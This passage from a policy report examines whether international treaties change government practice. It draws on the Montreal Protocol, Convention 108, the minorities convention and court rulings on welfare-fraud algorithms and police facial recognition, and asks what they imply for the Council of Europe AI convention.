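Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement rests on two environmental treaties. The review had no human rights treaty with enforcement to examine, so it cannot show how penalties would affect one. Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, so enforcement does not explain their success. They more likely succeed because trading partners can retaliate in kind.

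The review also apparently counted the European Convention on Human Rights among the 28 treaties with no enforcement, since Down To Earth names it among those with negative results. This is surprising because the convention has a court that issues binding judgments and orders governments to pay compensation. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's original plan for the review, defined enforcement more broadly, from fines to "naming and shaming". Public criticism is the main pressure available under the AI convention, so it matters whether a study counts it as enforcement.

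### Can such different studies be combined?

The studies in the review measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture. To combine them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one study finds that a trade treaty raised trade by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Its z-statistic is 2 / 0.5 = 4. Suppose another finds that a human rights treaty cut abuse by 20%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. Its z-statistic is 20 / 12, or about 1.7. The trade treaty's z-statistic is more than twice as large, even though its estimated effect is a tenth of the size.

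The z-statistic mostly measures how confidently researchers detected an effect, and it is much easier to be confident about trade because customs offices record it every day. Some of the gap between trade and human rights treaties may therefore reflect better data on trade. The review's plan included separate comparisons of studies that used the same indicator, which would help with this problem but would not correct for a poor indicator, such as a torture score.

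Combining studies reduces random error, but it does not remove an error they share. Many studies of human rights treaties use the same country scores, so if Fariss is right about stricter monitoring, most of them will err in the same direction.

A treaty may also work only under certain conditions, which an average may not show, as Simmons's results on religious freedom suggest. The result for the children's convention is also open to dispute. *Did the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2020) also used an interrupted time series and found that child mortality probably fell further than it would have without ratification. The effect depended on democracy and income.

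Treaty designs are also subject to a selection effect. Governments are more willing to accept penalties for breaking a promise they expect to keep, so treaties with enforcement may succeed because their members had already decided to comply. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that states mostly fall short for lack of capacity, and *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that the effort to put sanctions in treaties is "largely a waste of time". The ozone agreement suggests that this is too sweeping, but they were right that penalties do little good when a ministry doesn't know how to comply.

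The review's finding that oversight makes no difference may be compatible with Creamer and Simmons's finding that human rights practices improved as states reported to expert committees. The review compared treaties with an oversight mechanism to treaties without one, while Creamer and Simmons looked at how fully states took part in the mechanism after joining. A reporting duty that half the members ignore could therefore look useless in the first study and helpful in the second.

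In the review, studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest benefits, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none, according to Democracy Without Borders. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may produce the benefits, because they bring officials, campaigners and journalists together around a problem. If so, much of the AI convention's influence would already have occurred by the signing ceremony in 2024, rather than after it takes effect. But governments also tend to sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, and a study that measures from signature would attribute those changes to the treaty.

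### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting up and destroying it. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemicals.

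Negotiators of the ozone convention tried to agree on limits for CFCs and failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFCs in spray cans, as some had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its producers room to grow. The negotiators put what they could agree on into the convention and kept working on a protocol.

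In September 1987, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set limits and deadlines. Industrialised countries had to limit their annual consumption of five CFCs to 1986 levels from mid-1989, to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used very little could delay the cuts by ten years.

The protocol also required its parties to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later some products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost export markets, and a manufacturer had less to gain by moving there. Neumayer objects that states are reluctant to carry out most treaty penalties. The parties had a reason to enforce this import ban, because it protected their own companies from foreign rivals that still used the cheaper CFCs.

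China and India at first declined to join the protocol because it required them to pay for solving a problem that richer countries had largely caused. In 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund through which industrialised countries would cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund helped countries that lacked the capacity to comply, which was the problem the Chayeses stressed, and the trade restrictions discouraged countries from staying out.

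The cuts soon became much deeper. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could do this quickly because of an unusual rule. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a faster cut for a chemical the protocol already covers, a two-thirds majority that meets certain other conditions can impose it on every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

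Countries have since phased out nearly all production and use of the chemicals that the protocol controls. In 2023, a scientific panel backed by the United Nations expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Even in the ozone case, governments might have acted without the treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts of the late 1980s looked like what countries would have chosen in their own interest, since many cut more than the protocol then required. This is a serious reason to doubt that the first targets achieved much. The argument is less convincing for developing countries, whose later cuts followed trade restrictions and payments that existed only because of the protocol.

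Several conditions made the protocol possible. A few large chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Companies that could develop substitutes stood to profit if everyone had to stop using CFCs. The US government estimated that the reduction in skin cancers alone would make the cuts well worth their cost to Americans. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a drastic springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the danger easier for the public to grasp. Governments could also check compliance, because factories kept production figures and scientists could measure CFCs in the air.

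Under the climate convention's Kyoto Protocol, an industrialised country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. The penalty had little force against a country that could leave. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which was far off its target, gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments dropped penalties and let each country set its own target. Almost every part of an economy uses fossil fuels, so cutting them was much more expensive than replacing the gases that damage the ozone layer. Few governments would have agreed to stop trading with every country that refused to make cuts.

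### Could the AI convention gain a protocol?

The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention provides for further instruments on specific issues, but it sets no subject or date for a protocol. The Conference of the Parties may also discuss additions and changes to the convention.

Amending the convention itself would be very difficult, because the Committee of Ministers would have to approve the amendment and every party would then have to accept it before it took effect. If 20 parties wanted to narrow the national-security exemption and one did not, the exemption would stay as it is. The convention has no equivalent of the ozone rule that lets a large majority set a faster timetable for everyone.

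A separate protocol is more realistic, because it would bind only the states that ratified it. The Council of Europe has added two protocols to its 2001 convention on cybercrime, one in 2003 on racist material online and another in 2022 on electronic evidence. States might not have to wait for the AI convention to enter into force before adopting a protocol. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention took effect.

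The tobacco convention's timetable is less encouraging. Its only protocol, on illicit trade, dates from 2012 and did not take effect until 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. At the same pace, an AI protocol would appear in 2033 and bind its first parties in 2039. By then, governments will have replaced many of the systems they use today.

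Government AI also lacks most of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol. CFCs from any country damaged the ozone layer over every country, whereas a benefits office that wrongly stops payments harms people in its own country. Other governments would gain little by restricting trade with that country, and its companies have no obvious advantage that those governments could remove. The most capable AI models are somewhat more like CFCs, since a few companies make them and the harm could cross borders, but rules for those companies would do little to change how a city uses an ordinary fraud score.

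A protocol on government AI could still set deadlines and create a fund, as the ozone agreement did. It could, for example, require every welfare agency to publish a list of its AI systems by a set year, and pay for the work in countries that lack the staff. Journalists and campaigners could check whether the list existed and whether it included the systems they knew about. The governments with the most to hide could decline to ratify the protocol, and unlike a country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, they would lose no trade.

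## Two older Council of Europe treaties: data protection and national minorities

The Council of Europe had two general treaties with weak enforcement long before it drafted one on AI. Convention 108, on the automatic processing of personal data, opened for signature in January 1981. The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (the minorities convention) followed in February 1995. Every member state has joined Convention 108 and most have joined the minorities convention, so these governments have decades of experience with treaties much like the one on AI.

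### The duties in Convention 108

Convention 108 covers computer files on people, whether a ministry or a company keeps them. Whoever keeps a file must collect the data fairly and lawfully for a definite purpose. They must not hold more data than that purpose requires, or keep it longer than the purpose requires. Data about a person's race, politics, religion, health, sexual life or criminal convictions need extra safeguards in national law. People have a right to find out whether a file on them exists, to get a readable copy and to have mistakes corrected.

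These duties are general, but more definite than most of those in the AI convention. A judge can more easily decide whether an office refused to give someone a copy of their file than whether it took appropriate measures for transparency. Convention 108 also requires each government to give effect to its principles in national law by the time the treaty enters into force for that country.

Convention 108 has no court of its own. Its committee of government representatives can propose improvements and give opinions on the text but has no power under the 1981 rules to review individual countries. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a claim that a state broke Convention 108, although its judges consult the treaty when they interpret the right to private life.

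The original text gave governments two ways to protect security files. A government could depart from the main duties for state security if its law provided for this and the measure was necessary in a democratic society. It could also declare that it would not apply the convention to certain categories of files. It had to list those categories, but it did not have to show that excluding them was necessary.

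### Why Britain passed its 1984 Act

Britain's Data Protection Act 1984 is a well-known example of a treaty leading to a law, and the order of events supports this. In 1978, a committee chaired by Norman Lindop advised the British government to set up a data protection authority, but no bill followed. Britain signed Convention 108 in May 1981 and published proposals for a law in 1982. It passed the Act in July 1984 and ratified the treaty in 1987.

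The Act's contents also support it. Its principles closely follow the convention's, and it covered computer files but not paper ones, which the convention did not require it to cover. Lindop's committee had wanted codes of practice with legal force for different kinds of organisation. The government chose a lighter system and was unwilling to go much beyond the treaty's minimum.

But the government's 1982 White Paper also gave a commercial reason. Several European countries already restricted exports of personal data, and Sweden's data protection board had refused to let some records go to Britain. Under Convention 108, members could not normally block transfers to one another solely to protect privacy, but countries outside the treaty had no such guarantee. British computer bureaux processed data for customers abroad, and the government feared they would lose business.

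The treaty worked partly through this fear. Sweden's restrictions were older than Convention 108 and would have worried British firms without it, but under the convention a government could pass one law, ratify, and gain access to data from every other member. Convention 108 therefore rewards countries for joining, even though it does not punish members that break it. The AI convention gives its parties no comparable trade advantage.

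It is hard to say how much the fear of losing trade contributed, because foreign authorities blocked few transfers. Italy and Spain offer a rough comparison. Italy signed the convention in 1983 and faced the same rule on transfers, but had no general data protection law until the end of 1996, when EU law required one. Spain ratified in 1984 but didn't pass such a law until 1992. The treaty and the commercial risk were evidently not enough to produce a law promptly in every country. Britain also had a large data-processing industry and a detailed report from Lindop's committee, which probably helped.

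Without Convention 108, Britain would still have needed a data protection law by October 1998, the deadline in the EU's first data protection directive. On that assumption, the convention brought the law forward by up to 14 years. The effect could be larger, since the EU might have written its own rules later without the convention.

Spain's early ratification also had some effect. In 1986, a citizen named Francisco Javier Olaverri asked the authorities whether their computers held data about him, and they did not answer. He sued, and in 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour, using Convention 108 to interpret the Spanish constitution. By then, a British citizen could get the same information by writing a letter.

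The British Act did much less about the security services. It exempted personal data where national security required an exemption, and a certificate signed by a minister was conclusive proof of that need. A minister could therefore prevent people from seeing their files at MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, even though the Act gave them a right to see those held by a bank or a benefits office.

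### How EU law took over

The EU's 1995 directive built on Convention 108, as its preamble acknowledges, but the EU's courts could enforce it. Britain replaced the 1984 Act with a new one in 1998 to carry out the directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, added fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Since the mid-1990s, European governments that have tightened their data laws have mostly done so because of the EU.

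Convention 108 then began to follow EU law. A 2001 protocol called for independent supervisory authorities. According to a Council of Europe summary, the protocol also allowed data transfers to countries outside the treaty only if they could protect the data adequately. EU law already contained both requirements.

The EU also influences other countries, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to any country whose data protection it judges adequate. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, which argues that Canada should join the updated Convention 108, suggests that joining and properly enforcing the treaty may well be enough to meet the EU's standard. If so, part of the treaty's appeal comes from EU law. Joining isn't necessary, though, since the EU approved Argentina in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012, before either had joined Convention 108.

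Monaco recently changed its law to fit the treaty. On 3 December 2024, it passed one law authorising ratification of the updated convention and another rewriting its data protection rules to match, according to NEWS.MC. This looks much like what Britain did in 1984. Monaco is outside the EU but does most of its business with EU neighbours, so it probably had a commercial motive as well.

Convention 108 had 53 parties in 2018, and many other countries also used it as a model for their own laws, according to *Opening for signature of the Protocol amending the Convention 108* by the Polish data protection office (UODO). The AI convention cannot influence EU law as Convention 108 did, because the EU adopted its AI Act first. It could still be a useful starting point for countries that have no AI law and find the EU's Act too long to copy.

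### The 2018 rule on security data

The updated treaty, Convention 108+, will exist once a protocol opened for signature in October 2018 takes effect. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* sets out the text as it will then read. It gives people rights that matter for government algorithms. They can object to a decision that significantly affects them if it was made entirely by computer without considering their views, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. They can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

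If a city stopped a family's benefits because of a fraud score, the family could use this second right even if an official took the final decision. But the family would have to know about the score, and an agency does not have to tell people that it is processing data it obtained from someone else if a law expressly prescribes the processing.

The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) keeps the original requirements that security exceptions be necessary and provided for in national law. It adds that they must be proportionate and respect the essence of people's rights. It also abolishes the option of excluding whole categories of files, and existing declarations of that kind will lapse.

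Even an intelligence agency will have to follow some of the rules. It must process data lawfully and proportionately, with legal safeguards for sensitive information such as biometric data. It must also examine the likely effect on people's rights before it starts processing, though national law may adapt this duty to the type of processing.

Where necessary and proportionate, a government can also exempt data processing for national security or defence from scrutiny by the convention's international committee and from the ordinary data protection authority's powers to investigate and punish. The processing must still be subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law.

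A state can exempt an agency's model for rating air travellers as threats from the AI convention without telling anyone, but Convention 108+ would require the model to have a legal basis and an independent reviewer. The traveller might still never learn about the rating, because the state can restrict the right to see one's own data. But an independent reviewer with access to the agency's systems can examine the model without waiting for a traveller to complain, which avoids the main obstacle to challenging secret software. However, each state designs its own review, and outsiders may be unable to check its quality.

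Convention 108+ covers data that armies process, with limits only on how outsiders supervise it. The founding statute evidently did not prevent governments from agreeing to this, although it supplied the wording of the AI convention's defence exclusion. Governments could therefore probably have adopted a similar rule for military AI if they had wanted one.

France used the new security exception openly when it ratified the protocol in 2023, declaring that bodies processing data for security or defence would not have to report data breaches to the supervisory authority. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* reproduces the declaration, in which France cites the French law concerned and argues that the treaty allows the exception, so critics can at least read the argument and dispute it.

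### Four ratifications short

Moldova became the 34th state to ratify Convention 108+ on 15 May 2026, but the treaty needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The monthly lists in its *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) show no further ratifications of the convention from September to early November.

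The protocol's terms caused part of the delay. For the first five years, it could take effect only if every party to Convention 108 accepted it. From October 2023, it needed only 38 of them to accept it. Eleven states ratified it in 2023, but only three more had done so by mid-2026. At that rate, about one a year, the four ratifications still needed would take until around 2030.

Governments had already taken years to agree on the text. Work on the update began in about 2011, and in 2017 they still disagreed so much that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed that they give up on amending Convention 108 and write a new treaty if the disagreements lasted beyond the end of that year.

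Seven EU countries have signed the protocol without ratifying it: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. It would enter into force if any four of them ratified it. The GDPR already binds them to rules at least as strict in most areas, so ratification would change little at home and is probably a low priority. Norway's conduct fits this explanation. Since 2019 it has provisionally applied the protocol in its dealings with the few other states that do the same, but it has never ratified it.

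Some governments may also have held back from ratifying Convention 108+ to avoid its new security rule. EU data protection law does not cover national security, so this rule would add more to an EU country's obligations than any other part of the convention. But France and Germany have both ratified, and both have large intelligence services.

The committee cannot yet carry out its planned evaluations of countries. The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) reports that members worked on guidelines for data protection in systems based on large language models and again urged states to ratify. Guidelines can help a willing data protection office, but they do not show whether a particular government follows the treaty.

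### Visits and published opinions on minorities

The minorities convention relies on regular reviews by experts. Its duties include equal treatment, freedom to use a minority language, and participation in public life. Many are heavily qualified. For example, where there is enough demand, governments must "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" that children can learn a minority language. The treaty does not define a national minority, so governments have room to decide whom it protects, much as the AI convention lets them decide what counts as national security.

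Thirty-nine states had ratified the minorities convention before Russia withdrew in 2024. Four Council of Europe members, including France and Türkiye, have never signed it.

According to the Council of Europe, an Advisory Committee of eighteen independent experts reviews how the parties carry out the national minorities convention. Each government reports every five years. The experts compare its report with other sources, then visit the country to meet officials and members of minorities. Sammartino, in *Advisory Committee on the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities*, describes a visit to the Croatian-speaking community in Molise, in southern Italy. The delegation asked detailed questions about language teaching in schools and universities, funding for projects, and the local economy.

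After the visit, the committee drafts an opinion on the country and discusses it confidentially with the government before adopting the final version. This lets officials correct mistakes, but also press for softer wording. The committee then publishes the opinion within a set time, which the Council of Europe's *14th activity report* (2024) describes as a welcome change for minorities and civil society. The government can publish its reply alongside, as Italy did in May 2026. Finally, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopts a resolution on the country, but it cannot fine a state that ignores the resolution.

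### What governments changed and what they refused

In 2014, Britain recognised the Cornish as a national minority under the convention. Britain had previously applied the treaty only to groups that its race relations law recognised, and the Advisory Committee had urged a more flexible approach. The decision also had a political side, as the minister who announced it was a Liberal Democrat and his party held three of Cornwall's six parliamentary seats, with an election due the next year. The convention at least gave Cornish campaigners a specific status to ask for.

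Albania passed a law on national minorities in 2017. It recognised nine groups, including the Egyptians, whose exclusion the committee had questioned. Albania was also trying to join the EU, which wanted better protection for minorities, so the treaty explains only part of the change. The law did not work fully at first, and Nezavisen's *Albania needs to strengthen protection of national minority rights* reports that the committee had to ask for further legislation to put it into operation. The committee also objected that officials relied only on archives and the civil registry to check who belonged to a minority.

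Denmark has refused the committee's advice on whom the treaty covers and applies it only to the German minority in southern Jutland. The committee objected in its first opinion, in 2000, that Denmark had excluded groups such as the Roma from the outset. The Danish government replied that the Roma had no long-standing ties to the country, and it has maintained its position through later reviews.

Britain also refused one of the committee's requests on behalf of the Cornish, a tick box for Cornish identity on the census form. The 2021 census in England had no such box, so people had to write in "Cornish". Recognising the Cornish had required little of the government, but a tick box would have produced regular figures that campaigners could use to ask for money and services.

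In its fifth opinion on North Macedonia, the committee found that the authorities still applied the treaty mainly to the groups named in the constitution but showed some flexibility towards others, according to MIA's *North Macedonia makes significant progress in minority rights protection*.

### Weak evidence of an overall effect

These cases show that a government sometimes does what the committee recommends, but they don't show how often, or whether it would have done so anyway. There is surprisingly little research on this for a treaty with so many published reviews. In 2008, ten years after the convention took effect, Malloy, Medda-Windischer and colleagues were still working out how to measure its impact (*Indicators for Assessing the Impact of the FCNM in its State Parties*). Malloy's *Measuring the security of persons belonging to National Minorities* (about 2009) summarises a study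 for the convention's secretariat that was expressly not an empirical assessment of impact.

The committee's activity report lists many improvements, including better data collection, wider access to teaching in minority languages, and the return of property. The committee chose to highlight good practice, partly to counter the impression that nothing governments do is good enough. The report is therefore a useful collection of examples for other ministries but poor evidence of the treaty's average effect, especially as the committee is judging the results of its own work. The report also describes worsening treatment of minority languages in several countries.

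A 2004 study by the political scientist Judith Kelley provided a stronger test of international pressure. She examined disputes over ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia during the 1990s, when several European organisations were pressing for changes. Persuasion alone seldom changed policy when domestic opposition was strong. Governments were much more likely to act when membership of an organisation, above all the EU, depended on it. Her study was not specifically about the minorities convention, but it suggests that some of the eastern European reforms that might be credited to the convention owed more to the EU.

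Researchers could learn more from the committee's opinions from five rounds of reviews. They could count how many recommendations each country had carried out by its next review, and compare countries that were trying to join the EU with those that were not. They would still have to allow for easy recommendations, since experts may ask for a reform they know a ministry is already preparing.

### The three follow-up systems

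The AI convention's Conference of the Parties is closer to the data protection committee than to the experts on minorities.

| | Minorities convention | Convention 108 | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews governments | Independent experts, then the Committee of Ministers | Government representatives, once 108+ is in force | Government representatives |
| Regular national reports | Every five years | None required by the 1981 text | First within two years, then periodically |
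| Visits to countries | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Findings on each country | Published opinion and a resolution | Recommendations possible under 108+ | No procedure yet |

Convention 108+ would make it somewhat harder for government representatives to favour friendly states. They would need a four-fifths majority to recommend measures to a state that breaks the treaty, and that state could not vote. If the matter fell within the EU's powers, EU countries could not vote either, so they could not shield one another. The high majority would still make it hard to criticise a popular or powerful government.

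The minorities convention had a committee of experts from the start because its text required one. The members of Convention 108 are trying to add country reviews to their treaty, but after some 15 years of negotiation and ratification, the reviews have not begun. The AI convention's parties could avoid that delay by including expert reviews in their first rules of procedure, though one determined objector could block this.

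## Court rulings on government algorithms under the European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), signed in 1950, binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. Unlike the treaties on data protection and minorities, it has its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Someone who has lost in the national courts can take their government there, and the government must carry out the court's judgment. In most member states, people can also rely on the ECHR in national courts.

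The best-known rulings on government algorithms concern Article 8 of the ECHR, the right to respect for private life. A government may interfere with this right only if a clear enough law allows it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society, for example to prevent crime. After losing such cases, the Dutch government stopped using a system for detecting welfare fraud, British police rewrote their rules on facial recognition and kept using it, and Russia ignored the judgment against it.

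### SyRI and Dutch welfare fraud

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. At the request of a group of agencies, such as a city and the tax office, the Minister of Social Affairs linked their files on the people in a neighbourhood. The files could cover 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property and housing. The Hague District Court said in its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), that it was hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not have used.

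The software gave points for each warning sign, and more points for rarer ones. The government kept the real signs and scores secret, but gave parliament a few examples, such as a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. If, for example, the garages earned 4 points, the vehicles 7, and the threshold was 10, this person would be a potential hit. An analyst in the ministry's inspectorate then checked the hit for errors, and the minister could issue a "risk report", meaning the person was worth investigating. Officials could not impose a penalty based on the report alone, but the ministry could keep it for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it existed.

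In March 2018, several civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and Privacy First, sued the Dutch state together with two writers. A trade union federation joined them later. The groups challenged the legislation itself, so they did not need a plaintiff whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. The court ruled the two writers' claims inadmissible but let most of the groups proceed.

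The government refused to reveal its risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The judges could not check this. They accepted the government's word that SyRI did not use deep learning, but pointed out that the law would have allowed it.

The court agreed that fraud was costly enough to justify action and that the government may use risk profiles, but it objected to the lack of safeguards. The law did not explain how the model worked or how anyone had validated it. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary for a project, and no independent body reviewed the project as a whole. The government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts, and without seeing the model the judges could not tell whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants.

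Secrecy was a main reason why the government lost this case, because Article 8 required it to justify the interference and it could not do so without explaining the system. Secrecy usually protects a government from such lawsuits since, as Lupu argued, a court can do little for a plaintiff without proof.

On 5 February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect for the groups and the people they represented, and ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs. It refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data, and it left in place a broader provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. The court found SyRI unlawful "in its current form", so the government could have tried again with a more open model and an independent reviewer. The judgment is much narrower than Privacy First's description of it as an order to stop profiling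 citizens through large-scale data analysis.

Dutch judges may not overrule an act of parliament for violating the constitution, but they can set one aside if it conflicts with a treaty right that binds everyone, such as a right under the ECHR. EU law might have led to the same result, though. The claimants also relied on the GDPR, and the court used the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation to interpret Article 8 of the ECHR.

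The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, and SyRI ended. The government gave up little by ending it. Agencies had begun only five SyRI projects since 2015, and several cities, including Rotterdam, had stopped using it in 2019 because of the lawsuit. Until 2021, Rotterdam kept using its own machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate.

The SyRI ruling ended that system, but Dutch agencies continued to search linked government files for suspects. In June 2024, the Dutch Senate passed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", although the Dutch data protection authority had advised the Senate to reject it. The Act lets four partnerships of public bodies pool and analyse personal data, mainly to fight organised crime, money laundering and fraud. It reflects the SyRI ruling to some extent, since it forbids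 algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check.

### Live facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in public in 2017. The software compared each face that passed a camera with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If it found no match, it deleted the image automatically; otherwise, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to stop the person. The police had used the system on about 50 occasions by April 2019 and may have scanned some 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were not on a watchlist.

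Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near the cameras twice, on a city-centre street and at a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, but the police did not dispute that the software had scanned his face. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty, relying on data protection law, equality law and the ECHR, which the Human Rights Act lets people invoke in British courts.

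Bridges lost in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal in August 2020, according to the Court of Appeal's summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The judges found that the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules did not make clear where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe Article 8. The police had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the Equality Act required. Bridges could have won on this last ground without the ECHR, because the ground did not depend on it.

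Bridges lost on proportionality, which concerns whether the harm outweighed the benefits. The judges thought the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him minor. They also held that a minor effect does not become more serious because other people experience it too. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because the judges counted the benefits to the whole public but the harm to only one man. By that reasoning, scanning a million passers-by would be no harder to justify than scanning a thousand.

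The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, and the police did not appeal. They could comply by writing clearer rules, redoing their assessment and looking into possible bias. By May 2023, South Wales Police was scanning the crowds who had come to Cardiff for a Beyoncé concert.

### London's new rules and wider use

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. It allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the police choose crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons scoring in the top quarter within a local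 command's area count as hotspots, though officers also draw on "operational experience".

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that supports young people affected by violence, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy in court. In February 2024, before the police adopted the policy, the software had misidentified Thompson as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

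Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their case on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice held in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that the new policy was materially different from the one in the Bridges case. It set clear limits on why, where and against whom the police could use the cameras, and it required officers to consider proportionality before every deployment, including whether the cameras might discourage people from joining a lawful protest. The judges read "operational experience" as the evidence-based knowledge of the whole force, which excluded an individual officer's hunch.

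The ruling is a limited endorsement of police practice because the claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. They did not bring a claim under equality law or challenge the policy's proportionality, so, as Page points out, the judges never decided whether the scans were necessary. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculation. They accepted that the police might have used the same watchlist at two places, but considered this a matter of how officers applied the policy, which was not before them. Page reports that Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* explains that the appeal will seek to reserve the technology for the most serious cases.

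Meanwhile, police use of live facial recognition has grown. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police attached cameras to lampposts and other street fixtures and monitored them remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), almost as many as South Wales Police scanned in its first two years of using the technology. The pilot led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people who passed. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

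The government wants to expand police use of facial recognition further. It had already invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales when the Home Office published *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) on 4 November. The announcement cites a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon from the previous year. That figure is good evidence for the cameras only if crime fell by less in similar places without them.

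In the same announcement, the government promised a law specifically on facial recognition. Police would have to use it proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and test it independently for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The government's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the proposals but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, what oversight will mean in practice, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry into police technology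 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

The ECHR contributed at most indirectly to this bill. The High Court had ruled in April that the existing policy was clear enough, so no judge was forcing the government to legislate, and the government had opened its consultation in December 2025, before the ruling. The lawsuits may have kept the subject in the news, but ministers also had their own reason to act, since they described the existing rules as a "patchwork".

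The treaty's direct effect in Britain is easier to identify. Because of the Bridges ruling, a police force needs written criteria for its watchlists and locations, and it must look into bias before relying on facial recognition software. Someone like Thompson can now challenge a published policy. But the police scan far more people than when Bridges sued, and the rulings have given them a fairly clear guide to doing so lawfully.

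### A protester in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notifying the authorities, unless the demonstrator uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283 at the time).

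In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the police had found photographs of Glukhin on Telegram, a messaging service. Within days they identified him, found his address and arrested him at a metro station. According to the judgment, they could draw on Moscow's camera network. The city equipped more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition in September 2017, and by September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had it.

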